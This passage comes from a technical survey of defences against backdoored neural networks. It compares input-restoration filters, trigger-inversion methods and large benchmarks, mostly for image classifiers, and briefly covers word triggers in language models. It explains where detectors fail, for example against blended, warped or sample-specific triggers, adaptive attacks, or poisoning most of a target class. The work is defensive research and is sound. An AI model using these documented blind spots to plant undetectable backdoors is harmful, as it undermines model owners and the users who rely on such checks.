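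Against ordinary patch triggers, BDMAE raised the share of triggered traffic signs that the model classified correctly from 1.4% to 96%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean signs. On faces, it cut attack success from 100% to about 2%. Clean accuracy fell much more on varied photographs with 100 object classes, from 82% to 70% with a large autoencoder and to 59% with a smaller one, because the repair replaced details that the classifier needed.

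BDMAE also reduced the success rate of a sample-specific attack that used coloured curves and shapes as triggers. The rate fell from about 98% to 10–13% on CIFAR-10, and from 99% to 21–27% on traffic signs. So a trigger that changes from picture to picture can still be removed, as long as it occupies a limited part of each one.

*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) applies a similar idea to vision encoders, the models that BackdoorIDS was designed for. It slides a square mask of random pixels across the picture and records how similar each masked picture's embedding is to the original's. With the usual settings, a 15 × 15 mask moves one pixel at a time over a 32 × 32 picture, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 masked copies.

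The similarities should form one group for a clean picture and two for a triggered one, with high values where the mask misses the trigger and low values where it covers enough of the trigger to disable it. TrojanDec uses a statistical test to tell which case applies. If it finds two groups, it takes the masked copy with the lowest similarity, which probably has the trigger covered. It then fills in the masked area with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, while keeping the visible pixels fixed.

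In tests with six combinations of training data and task, TrojanDec missed at most 1.1% of triggered pictures and flagged at most 1.1% of clean ones. Results were similar for two widely used encoders, from Google and OpenAI, in which researchers had planted backdoors, though TrojanDec flagged 4.2% of clean pictures in one test. It also worked when the trigger was slightly larger than the mask, missing up to 4.4% of triggered pictures, because covering a quarter of the trigger was usually enough to disrupt it.

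After restoration, attack success fell from 100% to 1.4% on one set of photographs but only to 19% on house numbers. The 19% is not evidence that any of the backdoor remained, because even with a clean encoder, the classifier made so many mistakes that it assigned about 23% of these triggered house numbers to the target class. Restoration also mattered more for house numbers, where a square mask can hide most of a digit. Filling in the masked area raised accuracy on them from 38% to 60%.

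In the same experiments, Februus did nearly as well as TrojanDec on images of house numbers, where 20% of attacks still succeeded. On satellite images, 8.7% of attacks succeeded against Februus, compared with 1.1% against TrojanDec.

| Method | Access to the model | Clean data | What the defender gets | Published cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Gradients and feature maps | 100 pictures | Alarm | 2.5 seconds, partly estimated |
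| Februus | Gradients and feature maps | Thousands of unlabelled pictures, some labelled ones | Repaired picture | 6 to 30 milliseconds |
| BDMAE | Label | None | Repaired picture | About 50 runs of the autoencoder |
| TrojanDec | Embedding | None | Alarm and repaired picture | 1.9 milliseconds for detection alone |

"None" means the defender doesn't have to collect clean pictures. Both methods still rely on a restoration network trained on ordinary images, and the repair is likely to be worse when the defender's pictures look very different from its training images. TrojanDec's time comes from an A100, a much faster processor than the ones used for SentiNet and Februus, and doesn't include the diffusion model.

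### Triggers with no region to remove

These results support part of the third premise. Segmentation detectors can handle triggers they have never seen, in any position and sometimes in several pieces. But nearly all the attacks in these tests used triggers confined to a limited area. SentiNet is explicitly designed only for small, connected triggers that work on many pictures, BDMAE is designed only for local triggers, and TrojanDec assumes that the trigger is a patch.

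SentiNet depends on the trigger being small, but the trigger doesn't need a sharp outline, because the segmentation step uses edges only to find other objects in the picture. When a partly transparent adversarial patch covered more than about 35% of the picture, SentiNet no longer flagged it, although the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. SentiNet's pasting test also needs the trigger to work on other pictures, so source-specific and sample-specific triggers might escape it.

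A blended trigger that covers the whole picture changes every pixel slightly. The saliency map may still have a peak, perhaps over the stop sign, but cutting out that region removes much of the sign and leaves most of the pattern. If the defender cuts out the whole pattern, there is nothing left to restore the picture from.

Warping a stop sign moves each piece of it by a pixel or two but adds no foreign content. A piece cut from the warped image and pasted onto a clean one carries little of the distortion with it, and a program that fills in the gap works from surroundings that are also warped.

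TrojanDec's test needs some masked copies that leave the trigger intact and others that disrupt it. When Liu and colleagues made the mask too large, nearly every copy disrupted the trigger, so the two groups merged and the detector missed more attacks. A trigger that covers the whole picture should have a similar effect with a mask of any size. The usual 15 × 15 mask hides 22% of a 32 × 32 picture wherever it lands, so every copy loses about the same share of the pattern. The similarities may then form a single group, in which case the picture passes as clean.

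There is little direct evidence on this point. Liu and colleagues trained encoders with a blended trigger but reported no detection results for it, because they considered the attack not very successful. That was true for two of their three tasks, but on satellite images the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 74% for a clean encoder. BDMAE's tests include an attack called "Blended", but its trigger was a faint square of noise in the bottom right corner, so BDMAE still had a region to remove. Even there, it only lowered attack success on photographs from 68% to between 14% and 17%.

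Restoring the whole picture avoids the search for a region. DiffPure, a method from 2022 originally meant for other attacks, adds noise to the entire image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noisy version of a picture $x_0$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture survives. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the picture keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a blended pattern at $\lambda = 0.2$ contributes at most 0.19 to any pixel, less than the typical noise. An opaque patch can contribute up to 0.95, so much more of it should survive.

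This suggests that whole-image restoration might work better on the faint triggers that segmentation misses. But a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels may still be recognisable even when no single pixel is enough to reveal it, and the diffusion model may restore it as part of the picture. Adding more noise would remove more of the trigger, but also more of the fine detail that distinguishes one face or speed limit from another.

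In the BDMAE paper's tests on patch triggers, DiffPure only partly repaired the images, and many attacks still worked. It also altered facial features and sometimes failed to restore the digits on traffic signs. These tests don't show how well DiffPure would work against triggers that warp the image or blend a pattern across all of it.

A simpler whole-image change gives some support to the idea that faint triggers are fragile. In the same tests, shrinking each picture slightly and padding it back to its original size cut the success of the faint corner trigger from 68% to 5%, a better result than BDMAE's. Against ordinary patches on the same kind of photographs, the same treatment left attack success at 52%. Whole-image restoration therefore doesn't assume that a trigger occupies one region, but it works only if the trigger is more fragile than the content the classifier relies on. None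 of the methods discussed here has been shown to provide the widest coverage, as promised in the third premise. Trigger inversion doesn't have to begin with a region.

### Models whose own task is segmentation

Some defences protect models whose own task is segmentation, meaning that they label every pixel. A car may use such a model to tell road, vehicles and pedestrians apart, and a backdoor can make the model label another car as road. *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) corrects these models' outputs without retraining. It looks for pixels that the model labels "road" although their hidden-layer features still resemble those of a car, and shifts both the features and the output back towards "car". On street scenes with eight attacks, it reduced attack success from 61–97% to at most 7.9% for a convolutional model, and from 26–95% to at most 0.5% for a transformer. One of the attacks used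 a natural object as its trigger, but the results don't show that segmentation detectors handle varied attacks, because RePAIR doesn't cut out a trigger. It is closer to a feature detector and depends on a mismatch between features and labels at individual pixels, while a traffic-sign classifier gives only one label for the whole picture.

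## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Trigger inversion examines the classifier for a class that unusually small changes to the input can produce, which may indicate a backdoor. Image restoration instead repairs individual images, such as a photo of a stop sign.

### Neural Cleanse

Most later methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Making a clean model classify every kind of sign as a yield sign should require changing much of each image. A backdoor reduces the change needed to reach one class. If a small yellow square makes the model classify any sign as a speed limit sign, the smallest change that produces this result is no larger than the square.

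For each class $c$, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $v$ that solve

$$\min_{m,v}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot v),\, c\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the model, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model assigns the altered image to class $c$. Mask values run from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it), and their sum, $\|m\|_1$, measures the trigger's size. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the candidate trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean images to class $c$.

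The defender now has one mask size per class and needs to know whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a model has five classes, with masks of size 20, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation, is 5. The smallest mask scores

$$\frac{|20-100|}{1.4826 \times 5} \approx 10.8 ,$$

far above the threshold of 2. The factor 1.4826 converts the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Unusually large masks don't count.

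The result depends on how much the mask sizes for the other classes vary. If the sizes were 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, the median absolute deviation would be 40 and the same mask of 20 would score 1.3, so the model would pass. The test also assumes that most classes are not targets, because many small masks would lower the median.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models for digits, traffic signs and faces, and on their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had a class that scored above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others.

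The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the attackers' own triggers, but did not always look like them. For traffic signs, the attacker's white square covered 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and was in the same place. In one face model, built with a different attack, the original square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 311 and was elsewhere in the picture. A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence that a model contains a shortcut, but it does not reliably show what sticker to look for on the road.

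A separate search for each class also takes time. For the model with 1,283 people, the searches took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when the program dropped unpromising classes early.

### Searching beyond the pixels

Neural Cleanse searches for a fixed pattern, which a warping trigger doesn't have. The search may still find a patch that produces the target label, but it may not be small enough to stand out.

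This is why Wang, Mei and colleagues used hidden-layer features in their 2022 method, FeatureRE. They observed that triggered images, however different they look, tend to produce nearly the same values in certain neurons. Suppose a network has only three features and classifies an image as "speed limit" whenever the third equals 7. A triggered stop sign might give $(2, 5, 7)$ and a triggered yield sign $(6, 1, 7)$. All such points lie on a plane, where the first two features no longer affect the classification.

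FeatureRE therefore searches for a small mask over the features, along with a program $F$ that alters images. Write $A$ for the layers that compute the features and $B$ for the layers that turn them into an answer. For each candidate class $c$, the search minimises

$$\ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot s),\, c\big), \qquad s = \text{average of } m\odot A(F(x)) .$$

FeatureRE takes the features of a clean image, overwrites a few of them with the values that $F$ produces, and checks whether the model's answer becomes $c$. Three constraints keep the search from finding a meaningless trigger: $F$ may change the image only slightly, the overwritten features must be nearly the same for every image, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. It flags the model if the recovered trigger works more than 80% of the time.

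The method averaged 93% detection accuracy in its designers' own tests, with ten clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, where half the models were backdoored, it classified 98% of models correctly for patch triggers, 93% for image filters or warps, and 95% for sample-specific triggers. K-Arm, an older method that searches for a pattern in the pixels, reached 100% for patches but 50% for filters, which is no better than guessing.

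FeatureRE assumes that trigger features and ordinary features vary independently. An adaptive attack targeting this assumption reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, though the model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94% to 87%.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) went further in *UNICORN* and made the kind of trigger part of the search. Their definition of a triggered image is

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot \phi(x) + m\odot v\big),$$

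where $\phi$ converts the image into some other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Other choices can make a widespread change compact. Faint stripes across a stop sign alter nearly every pixel, for example, but only a few entries in a list of the image's frequencies. Unicorn doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so it trains two neural networks to approximate $\phi$ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

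With so much freedom, the search could easily find a general distortion unrelated to the backdoor. Unicorn limits this risk by requiring the altered image to resemble the original and the recovered trigger to work regardless of the image's other features. Without the second requirement, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% in one set of tests.

Across eight attacks, the triggers Unicorn recovered activated the known backdoor 95.6% of the time on average. On one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse's triggers worked 92% of the time for a patch but only 62% for a warp and 56% for an attack that reduces the number of colours. Unicorn's worked at least 99% of the time for all three. These figures don't measure how often either method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

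### Starting from the ordinary features

Both FeatureRE and Unicorn still have to guess a target class before they can look for its trigger. BTI-DBF, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, reverses the order. The defender has clean images with correct labels and so can identify the features that ordinary classification depends on. Whatever remains may belong to the backdoor. The method finds a mask that minimises

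$$\ell\big(B(A(x)\odot m),\, y\big) - \ell\big(B(A(x)\odot(1-m)),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The features inside the mask should give the right answer, and those outside it should give a wrong one. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images slightly, so that the features inside the mask stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The class to which the model assigns most of the altered images is the suspected target.

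This takes one search instead of one per class, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of Unicorn's time. It identified the right target class in at least 98% of trials for each of six attacks. Neural Cleanse was right in every trial for patch, blended and clean-label attacks, but in only 16% to 18% of trials for warps, sample-specific triggers and colour reduction. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

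Unicorn named the right class in only 34% of trials with colour reduction, even though the triggers it recovered had worked well in its designers' tests. The results are compatible because a search that finds an effective trigger for the true target may find equally effective ones for other classes. Every model in the BTI-DBF comparison had a backdoor, so it gives no false positive rate.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a feature mask with noise in the network's weights. It changes each neuron's weights by a small percentage, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. A clean sign reader then makes errors spread across many classes, while a backdoored one tends to answer "speed limit" too often, because disturbing the neurons that serve the backdoor activates it. Masking the features needed for ordinary classification makes this difference clearer. BAN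 flags the model if its wrong answers concentrate in one class. The defender learns the target class but gets no picture of the trigger.

### Newer methods can miss simple patches

Xu, Liu and colleagues ran BAN and several earlier methods on the same CIFAR-10 models. Adding up their results for three network designs, with 20 models of each design per row, gives the number of models flagged out of 60:

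| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Sample-specific | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Colour reduction | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse missed every sample-specific backdoor, as expected from its assumptions. It found more of the *BadNets* patches than FeatureRE, Unicorn or BTI-DBF, although these later methods might have been expected to handle them easily. Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms, while Unicorn flagged a third of the clean models.

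BTI-DBF did much worse before Xu, Liu and colleagues corrected it. On one network design, the original version flagged all 20 models with colour-reduction triggers and 19 of 20 with sample-specific ones, but only 5 of 20 with patches and none with blended triggers. The original objective did not penalise mask size, so the mask could grow until every feature was classed as ordinary and none was left for the backdoor. Adding a penalty raised the count to 18 for patches and 20 for blended triggers.

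This correction doesn't fully explain why newer methods struggle with patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves weaker traces in the features than a warp does. When they kept only the features outside the mask, a network with a patch backdoor still answered mostly correctly, with a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.34 for a network with a warp backdoor. Methods designed to find prominent backdoor features can therefore miss weak ones, so a method that detects warps may not detect a patch such as a yellow square.

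BAN avoided this problem in its designers' tests, though it found slightly fewer blended triggers than Neural Cleanse.

### Distinguishing triggers from other shortcuts

Carefully chosen patterns of faint noise can make even a clean model misclassify inputs, and an inversion method may wrongly identify one as a trigger. *DISTIL*, by Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), tries to prevent this by limiting the search to patterns that a diffusion model can generate.

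At each step of the diffusion process, the suspect classifier's gradients push the image towards a target class and away from a source class, such as towards "speed limit" and away from "stop". A little added noise disrupts fragile patterns that work only when every pixel is exactly right. DISTIL then adds the result to real images of the source class and calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \big(p_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{source}}\big).$$

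If the altered stop signs get a probability of 0.9 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "stop", the score is 0.85. If they get 0.3 and 0.6, it is −0.3. The highest score over all pairs of classes determines whether the model is suspect. With 43 kinds of traffic sign there are 1,806 pairs, but a faster version tests only the most dissimilar source class for each target, which leaves 43.

DISTIL reconstructs the trigger without any data, but its score requires some images of the source classes, so Mirzaei and colleagues' description of the method as needing no data is only partly true. They also chose its settings using training models from TrojAI, a US research programme that has released collections of clean and backdoored models. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points when they used fixed settings instead.

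DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy on BackdoorBench, a public collection covering many attacks, and led the other methods in most of its tests. BTI-DBF was slightly better on one clean-label attack in all three image collections. K-Arm beat DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI rounds, with the largest gap being 91.3% to 83.1%. Mirzaei and colleagues note that these rounds mainly contain patch triggers, so this is a second case where an older method did better on the attack it was designed for.

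A class's own features can also look like a trigger. If a small red octagon can make many pictures look like stop signs, the mask for "stop" will be small even in a clean model. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) address this in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Their method, which is added to existing detectors, learns which features normally identify each class and penalises any candidate trigger that relies on them.

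They explain the idea with a simple linear classifier, where the detector looks for the class that can reach the highest score. Suppose an ordinary class can reach 5 through its own features. The target class can reach 4 through its own features and 2 through the trigger, and these two directions are at right angles, so its maximum is $\sqrt{4^2+2^2} \approx 4.5$ and the ordinary class looks more suspicious. If the detector can't use a class's own features, the ordinary class drops to 0 and the target class keeps 2. In a deep network the separation is only approximate, so the method penalizes the use of a class's own features instead of strictly banning it.

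Yang and colleagues tested detectors against attacks with the lowest poisoning rates that still worked. On CIFAR-10, the addition raised Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 90% to 100% for patches, from 26% to 54% for warps and from 44% to 74% for sample-specific triggers. It did not reduce false alarms there, as Neural Cleanse flagged clean models in 28% of trials without the addition and 30% with it. Xu, Liu and colleagues found no false alarms. The difference may be partly because Yang and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse only ten clean images per class.

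The best overall results came from adding the penalty to MMBD, a detector that looks for an input that gives one class the largest lead over the others. MMBD inspects the finished model but doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so its success is weak evidence about how well trigger inversion works.

Other methods also performed poorly at low poisoning rates. Unicorn detected 54% of patch backdoors when the attacker had altered 0.1% of the training data, compared with a published 95% at 5%. BTI-DBF detected 72%, but with a decision rule that flagged every clean model. A stricter rule still flagged 60% of clean models and detected only 12% of the patch backdoors. Xu, Liu and colleagues had seen no false alarms from the original BTI-DBF on 20 clean models. The original tests contained no clean models, and the teams may have used different rules for deciding when a suspected target class counts as a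 backdoor.

### How much of the third premise holds

Inversion comes closer to the third premise than segmentation does, because its search isn't restricted to one region of an image. FeatureRE, Unicorn, BTI-DBF and BAN all found many backdoors with warps or sample-specific triggers. But the methods together cover a wider range of attacks than any one of them does. Running several and rejecting a model if any of them flags it would help with detection but raise more false alarms. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, using Neural Cleanse and Unicorn together would have rejected a third of the clean models.

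Source-specific triggers remain difficult to detect. Neural Cleanse found 94% of the patch backdoors that Yang and colleagues aimed at a single source class, probably because such triggers often unintentionally work on other classes too. When the researchers suppressed this side effect, Neural Cleanse found only 48%, or 66% with their addition.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from a much larger programme. Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, but it had trouble when several triggers led to the same class or when a trigger resembled ordinary content.

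The same approach is now being applied to other kinds of model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a trigger for each class in a model that matches images with text, using about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's task. For language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies class subspace orthogonalization to triggers made of words. Several older methods could recover a one-token trigger in some settings but fell much further behind CSO-LLM on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", so here too, success with the simplest trigger is a poor guide to how a method handles harder ones.

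Nearly all of these methods also need the model's weights to compute gradients or read features. DeBackdoor is an exception, because Popovic and colleagues designed it for models whose weights are unavailable.

### From a recovered trigger to a live filter

Inversion checks a model before use and doesn't screen live inputs. According to the TrojAI report, the method's computing demands make it poorly suited to real-time use. A defender who finds a backdoor can reject the model or, if there is no alternative, use the recovered trigger to help build a separate filter for live inputs.

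Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a filter that monitors the neurons most responsive to the recovered trigger. In their traffic-sign model, the average activation of these neurons was 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the recovered trigger and 304 for images with the attacker's trigger. The recovered trigger was therefore similar enough to the attacker's to identify which neurons to monitor.

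Xu, Huang and colleagues instead trained a program to undo the changes that BTI-DBF's generator makes, and ran every incoming picture through it. On traffic signs with a warp trigger, this cut attack success from almost 100% to zero, and clean accuracy was 94%. Februus left attack success at 32% and reduced clean accuracy to 28%.

However, the filter depends on how well the inversion recovers the trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues reported that the filter cut the success rate of a blended attack on CIFAR-10 to 1%. When *REFINE* (2025) repeated the inversion on the same kind of attack, the recovered pattern differed greatly from the real trigger, and the filter cleaned the triggered images poorly. A filter trained on the wrong pattern can damage ordinary features while leaving the trigger largely intact.

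## How detectors fare against different kinds of attack

Most of the detection rates given so far come from separate experiments with different networks, attacks and thresholds. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to compare defences under common conditions. It reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences and reports more than 3,000 new experiments.

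The experiments covered 16 defences, four network designs (three convolutional networks and a transformer) and five attacks. One attack used a BadNets patch, another a blended pattern and a third a warp. AdvDoor adds one optimised noise pattern to every picture, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The pictures came from three collections of increasing difficulty: handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

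Spectral Signatures was the best-known feature detector in the test, and SCALE-UP was the perturbation detector. Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN inspected finished models. Abad and colleagues did not test any segmentation detector, so their results can't support or refute the part of the third premise about segmentation.

### What two filters leave behind

These are the averages for CIFAR-100 over all attacks and networks:

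| Poisoning rate | Attack success after Spectral Signatures | Clean accuracy | Attack success after SCALE-UP | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6% | 69.1% | 0.6% | 62.4% |
| 0.5% | 41.4% | 53.6% | 48.6% | 62.2% |
| 1% | 63.5% | 57.9% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 55.0% | 78.0% | 61.2% |
| 20% | 95.3% | 46.5% | 84.3% | 55.5% |

The undefended networks averaged an attack success rate of about 74% and a clean accuracy of about 75%, counting every combination of attack and network equally. The four attack success rates average 70% with Spectral Signatures and 68% with SCALE-UP. These averages weight the attacks slightly differently, but neither filter seems to have lowered attack success much.

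Spectral Signatures and SCALE-UP also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. The undefended networks classified about 80% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 69% with Spectral Signatures and 62% with SCALE-UP. SCALE-UP doesn't retrain the network, so its loss probably comes from false alarms on clean pictures.

A filter can find most of the poisoned examples in training data and still leave enough for the attack to work, as Le and colleagues showed for program code. Subtracting the attack's success rate after filtering from 100% therefore does not give a detection rate.

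When a detector filters live inputs, the attack success rate depends on which pictures the researchers count. If SCALE-UP blocks 80 of 100 triggered pictures, for example, and the trigger works on 19 of the 20 that get through, the rate is 19% for all triggered pictures but 95% for those that got through. Abad and colleagues attribute the high rates to backdoors remaining active on the samples the filters let through, which fits either way of counting.

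The rise in attack success with the poisoning rate also has more than one cause. Some attacks are weak to begin with, and more poison generally makes them stronger. The warp attack, for example, averaged only 34% to 48% success on undefended convolutional networks. The mix of attacks also changes. Narcissus can alter only pictures of the target class, which make up just 1% of CIFAR-100, so it drops out of the averages at poisoning rates of 5% and 20%.

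### The share of the target class

Spectral Signatures had a further handicap in this test. It needs the poisoned examples to be a minority of their class, and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives a formula for checking that. If the target class originally makes up a share $q$ of the data and the attacker moves a share $p$ into it, the poisoned part of the class is

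$$\frac{p}{q+p} .$$

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so $q = 0.1$. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, poisoned images make up 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class, so at the highest rate they are no longer a minority. Activation Clustering caught 92%, 96% and 0% of the poisoned images at these rates. The AUROC of Spectral Signatures fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and then to 0.55, which is close to guessing.

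CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so the same poisoning rates affect the target class much more. When an attack changes labels, poisoned images make up about 33%, 50%, 83% and 95% of the target class at the four rates tested. Tran and colleagues had tested their method with shares of roughly 5% to 9%. Three of the four rates broke the method's basic assumption, and at the two highest it should tend to discard the target class's clean images first.

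This makes the result less damaging to Spectral Signatures as a method, but it doesn't help the defender much. An attacker who can add enough poisoned images to make up most of one class can apparently defeat this filter without knowing anything else about it, though a person looking through that class might notice that most of its pictures were wrong. The explanation also doesn't apply to SCALE-UP, which doesn't use the training data.

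On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, even the lowest poisoning rate gives a poisoned share of 83%. Spectral Signatures and SCALE-UP both left average attack success rates of at least 79%, and clean accuracy was below 20%. Some of these runs probably failed outright. Even with no attack, the "attack success" rate after SCALE-UP was 33%, which a backdoor can't have caused.

Other kinds of defence did better on CIFAR-100. NAD, which repairs a finished network by training it to imitate a cleaner one, left 25% attack success at the highest poisoning rate and kept 62% clean accuracy. PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor during training, left 21% and kept 61%. Because neither method has to identify the poisoned pictures, both can sometimes weaken a backdoor that a filter misses, but both failed on ImageNet-1K.

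Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably understates the performance of several methods. The choice is realistic, though, since a defender who doesn't know the attack has little basis for tuning the settings. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

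### Inspecting finished models

The same team tested Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN separately because these methods evaluate whole models. They poisoned ten models and checked whether each method identified them. They tested all three methods on CIFAR-100, but only Neural Cleanse and BAN on digits, because Unicorn could not handle greyscale images without changes.

The methods detected successful *BadNets* and AdvDoor backdoors across the networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. On digits, Narcissus succeeded less than 0.2% of the time, so a method that judged those models clean missed almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded between 47% and 84% of the time without a defence. Ten models are too few for precise rates, and a test of only poisoned models cannot measure the false positive rate.

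Inversion can still work against some clean-label attacks. In the BTI-DBF comparison, Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class in every trial of an older clean-label attack. Inversion methods examine the trained model without its training labels, so what they can recover depends on the shortcut the model learned, and two clean-label attacks may leave quite different shortcuts.

### BackdoorBench

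Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, report an even larger set of tests, with 12 attacks, 16 defences and 11,492 evaluations. They used four network designs, four image collections and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Their main summary score combines the fall in attack success, $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$, with the loss of clean accuracy, $\Delta_{\text{ACC}}$:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2} .$$

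A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores $(0.90 - 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935$. Most defences scored well against *BadNets*, but scores against the blended attack were low on all four datasets. A faint fixed pattern over the whole picture was therefore harder to defend against than a small opaque patch, though someone looking at single pixels might expect the opposite.

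Wu and colleagues found Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures "quite ineffective" on every dataset and advised against using them further. With both methods, attack success after filtering generally rose with the poisoning rate, because more poisoned images got past the filter. This agrees with the results on CIFAR-100. But Wu and colleagues judged the methods by how the retrained network behaved, so the methods could still have high detection rates at some poisoning rates.

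Some defences can work better at higher poisoning rates. One method in the benchmark, ABL, sets aside the examples that a network learns fastest. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 examples it set aside were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 5%, but all of them were at 10%. A detector tested at only one rate could therefore look useless or perfect, depending on the rate.

A third comparison, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), ranks the Spectral Signatures filter differently. It puts several attacks into one training set, which most tests don't do. Spectral Signatures was the best of the established defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on German traffic signs. BaDLoss, a new method introduced in the paper, did much better than Spectral Signatures. Given these studies, a claim about how well Spectral Signatures works is hard to defend unless it specifies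 the dataset and the poisoning rate.

### Which attacks a detector "supports"

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of attack that earlier detectors can handle. It lists SentiNet, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, STRIP and Neural Cleanse as able to handle triggers that are the same in every picture and work on every class, but as unsuitable for source-specific and sample-specific triggers. It lists SCAn as able to handle source-specific triggers but not sample-specific ones, and Beatrix and TED as able to handle both.

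This list classifies designs, and test results don't always agree with it. SCAn removed most of the poison from two sample-specific attacks in tests by Qi and colleagues, although Zhang and colleagues mark it as unsuitable. SentiNet is the only segmentation detector in this comparison, and no test accompanies its entry. *TED++* points out that TED's original image tests covered only four attacks.

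Zhang and colleagues did measure several other detectors. They trained 200 backdoored models for each attack and dataset, along with 200 clean models per dataset, and adapted STRIP to judge whole models. These are the shares of backdoored models that STRIP detected:

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99% | 98% | 16% | 97% |
| Blended | 1% | 95% | 10% | 98% |
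| Source-specific patch | 25% | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| Sample-specific | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 32% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. False positive rates in these tests ranged from 1% to 8%, so a detection rate of 6% is no better than flagging models at random.

The results support the usual account that STRIP is weak against source-specific and sample-specific triggers. Detection also depended heavily on the images and the network, which differed between datasets. STRIP nearly always detected the blended attack on traffic signs but almost never on digits, so the kind of attack is evidently not enough to predict whether STRIP will catch it.

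In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected only 8% of the CIFAR-10 models with patch backdoors, compared with 56 out of 60 in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues. The networks, attack settings and thresholds all differed. The published thresholds had worked extremely poorly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so they set new ones using known clean and backdoored models, aiming for fewer than 5% false alarms. Both teams were also comparing Neural Cleanse with a detector of their own. The roughly tenfold gap on the simplest attack is a good reason not to treat either figure as the method's true detection rate.

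Their own detector, BARBIE, uses hidden-layer features to judge a finished model without any pictures. It constructs typical features $v_b$ and $v_k$ for each pair of classes, and finds the smallest $\beta$ for which the mixture

$$(1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k$$

makes the model answer $k$. If $\beta$ has to reach 0.9, class $b$'s features dominate the answer, and if 0.1 is enough, they give way easily. Either can be a sign of a backdoor. A trigger that works on every picture tends to produce unusually dominant features, while a sample-specific one tends to produce features that hardly affect other pictures.

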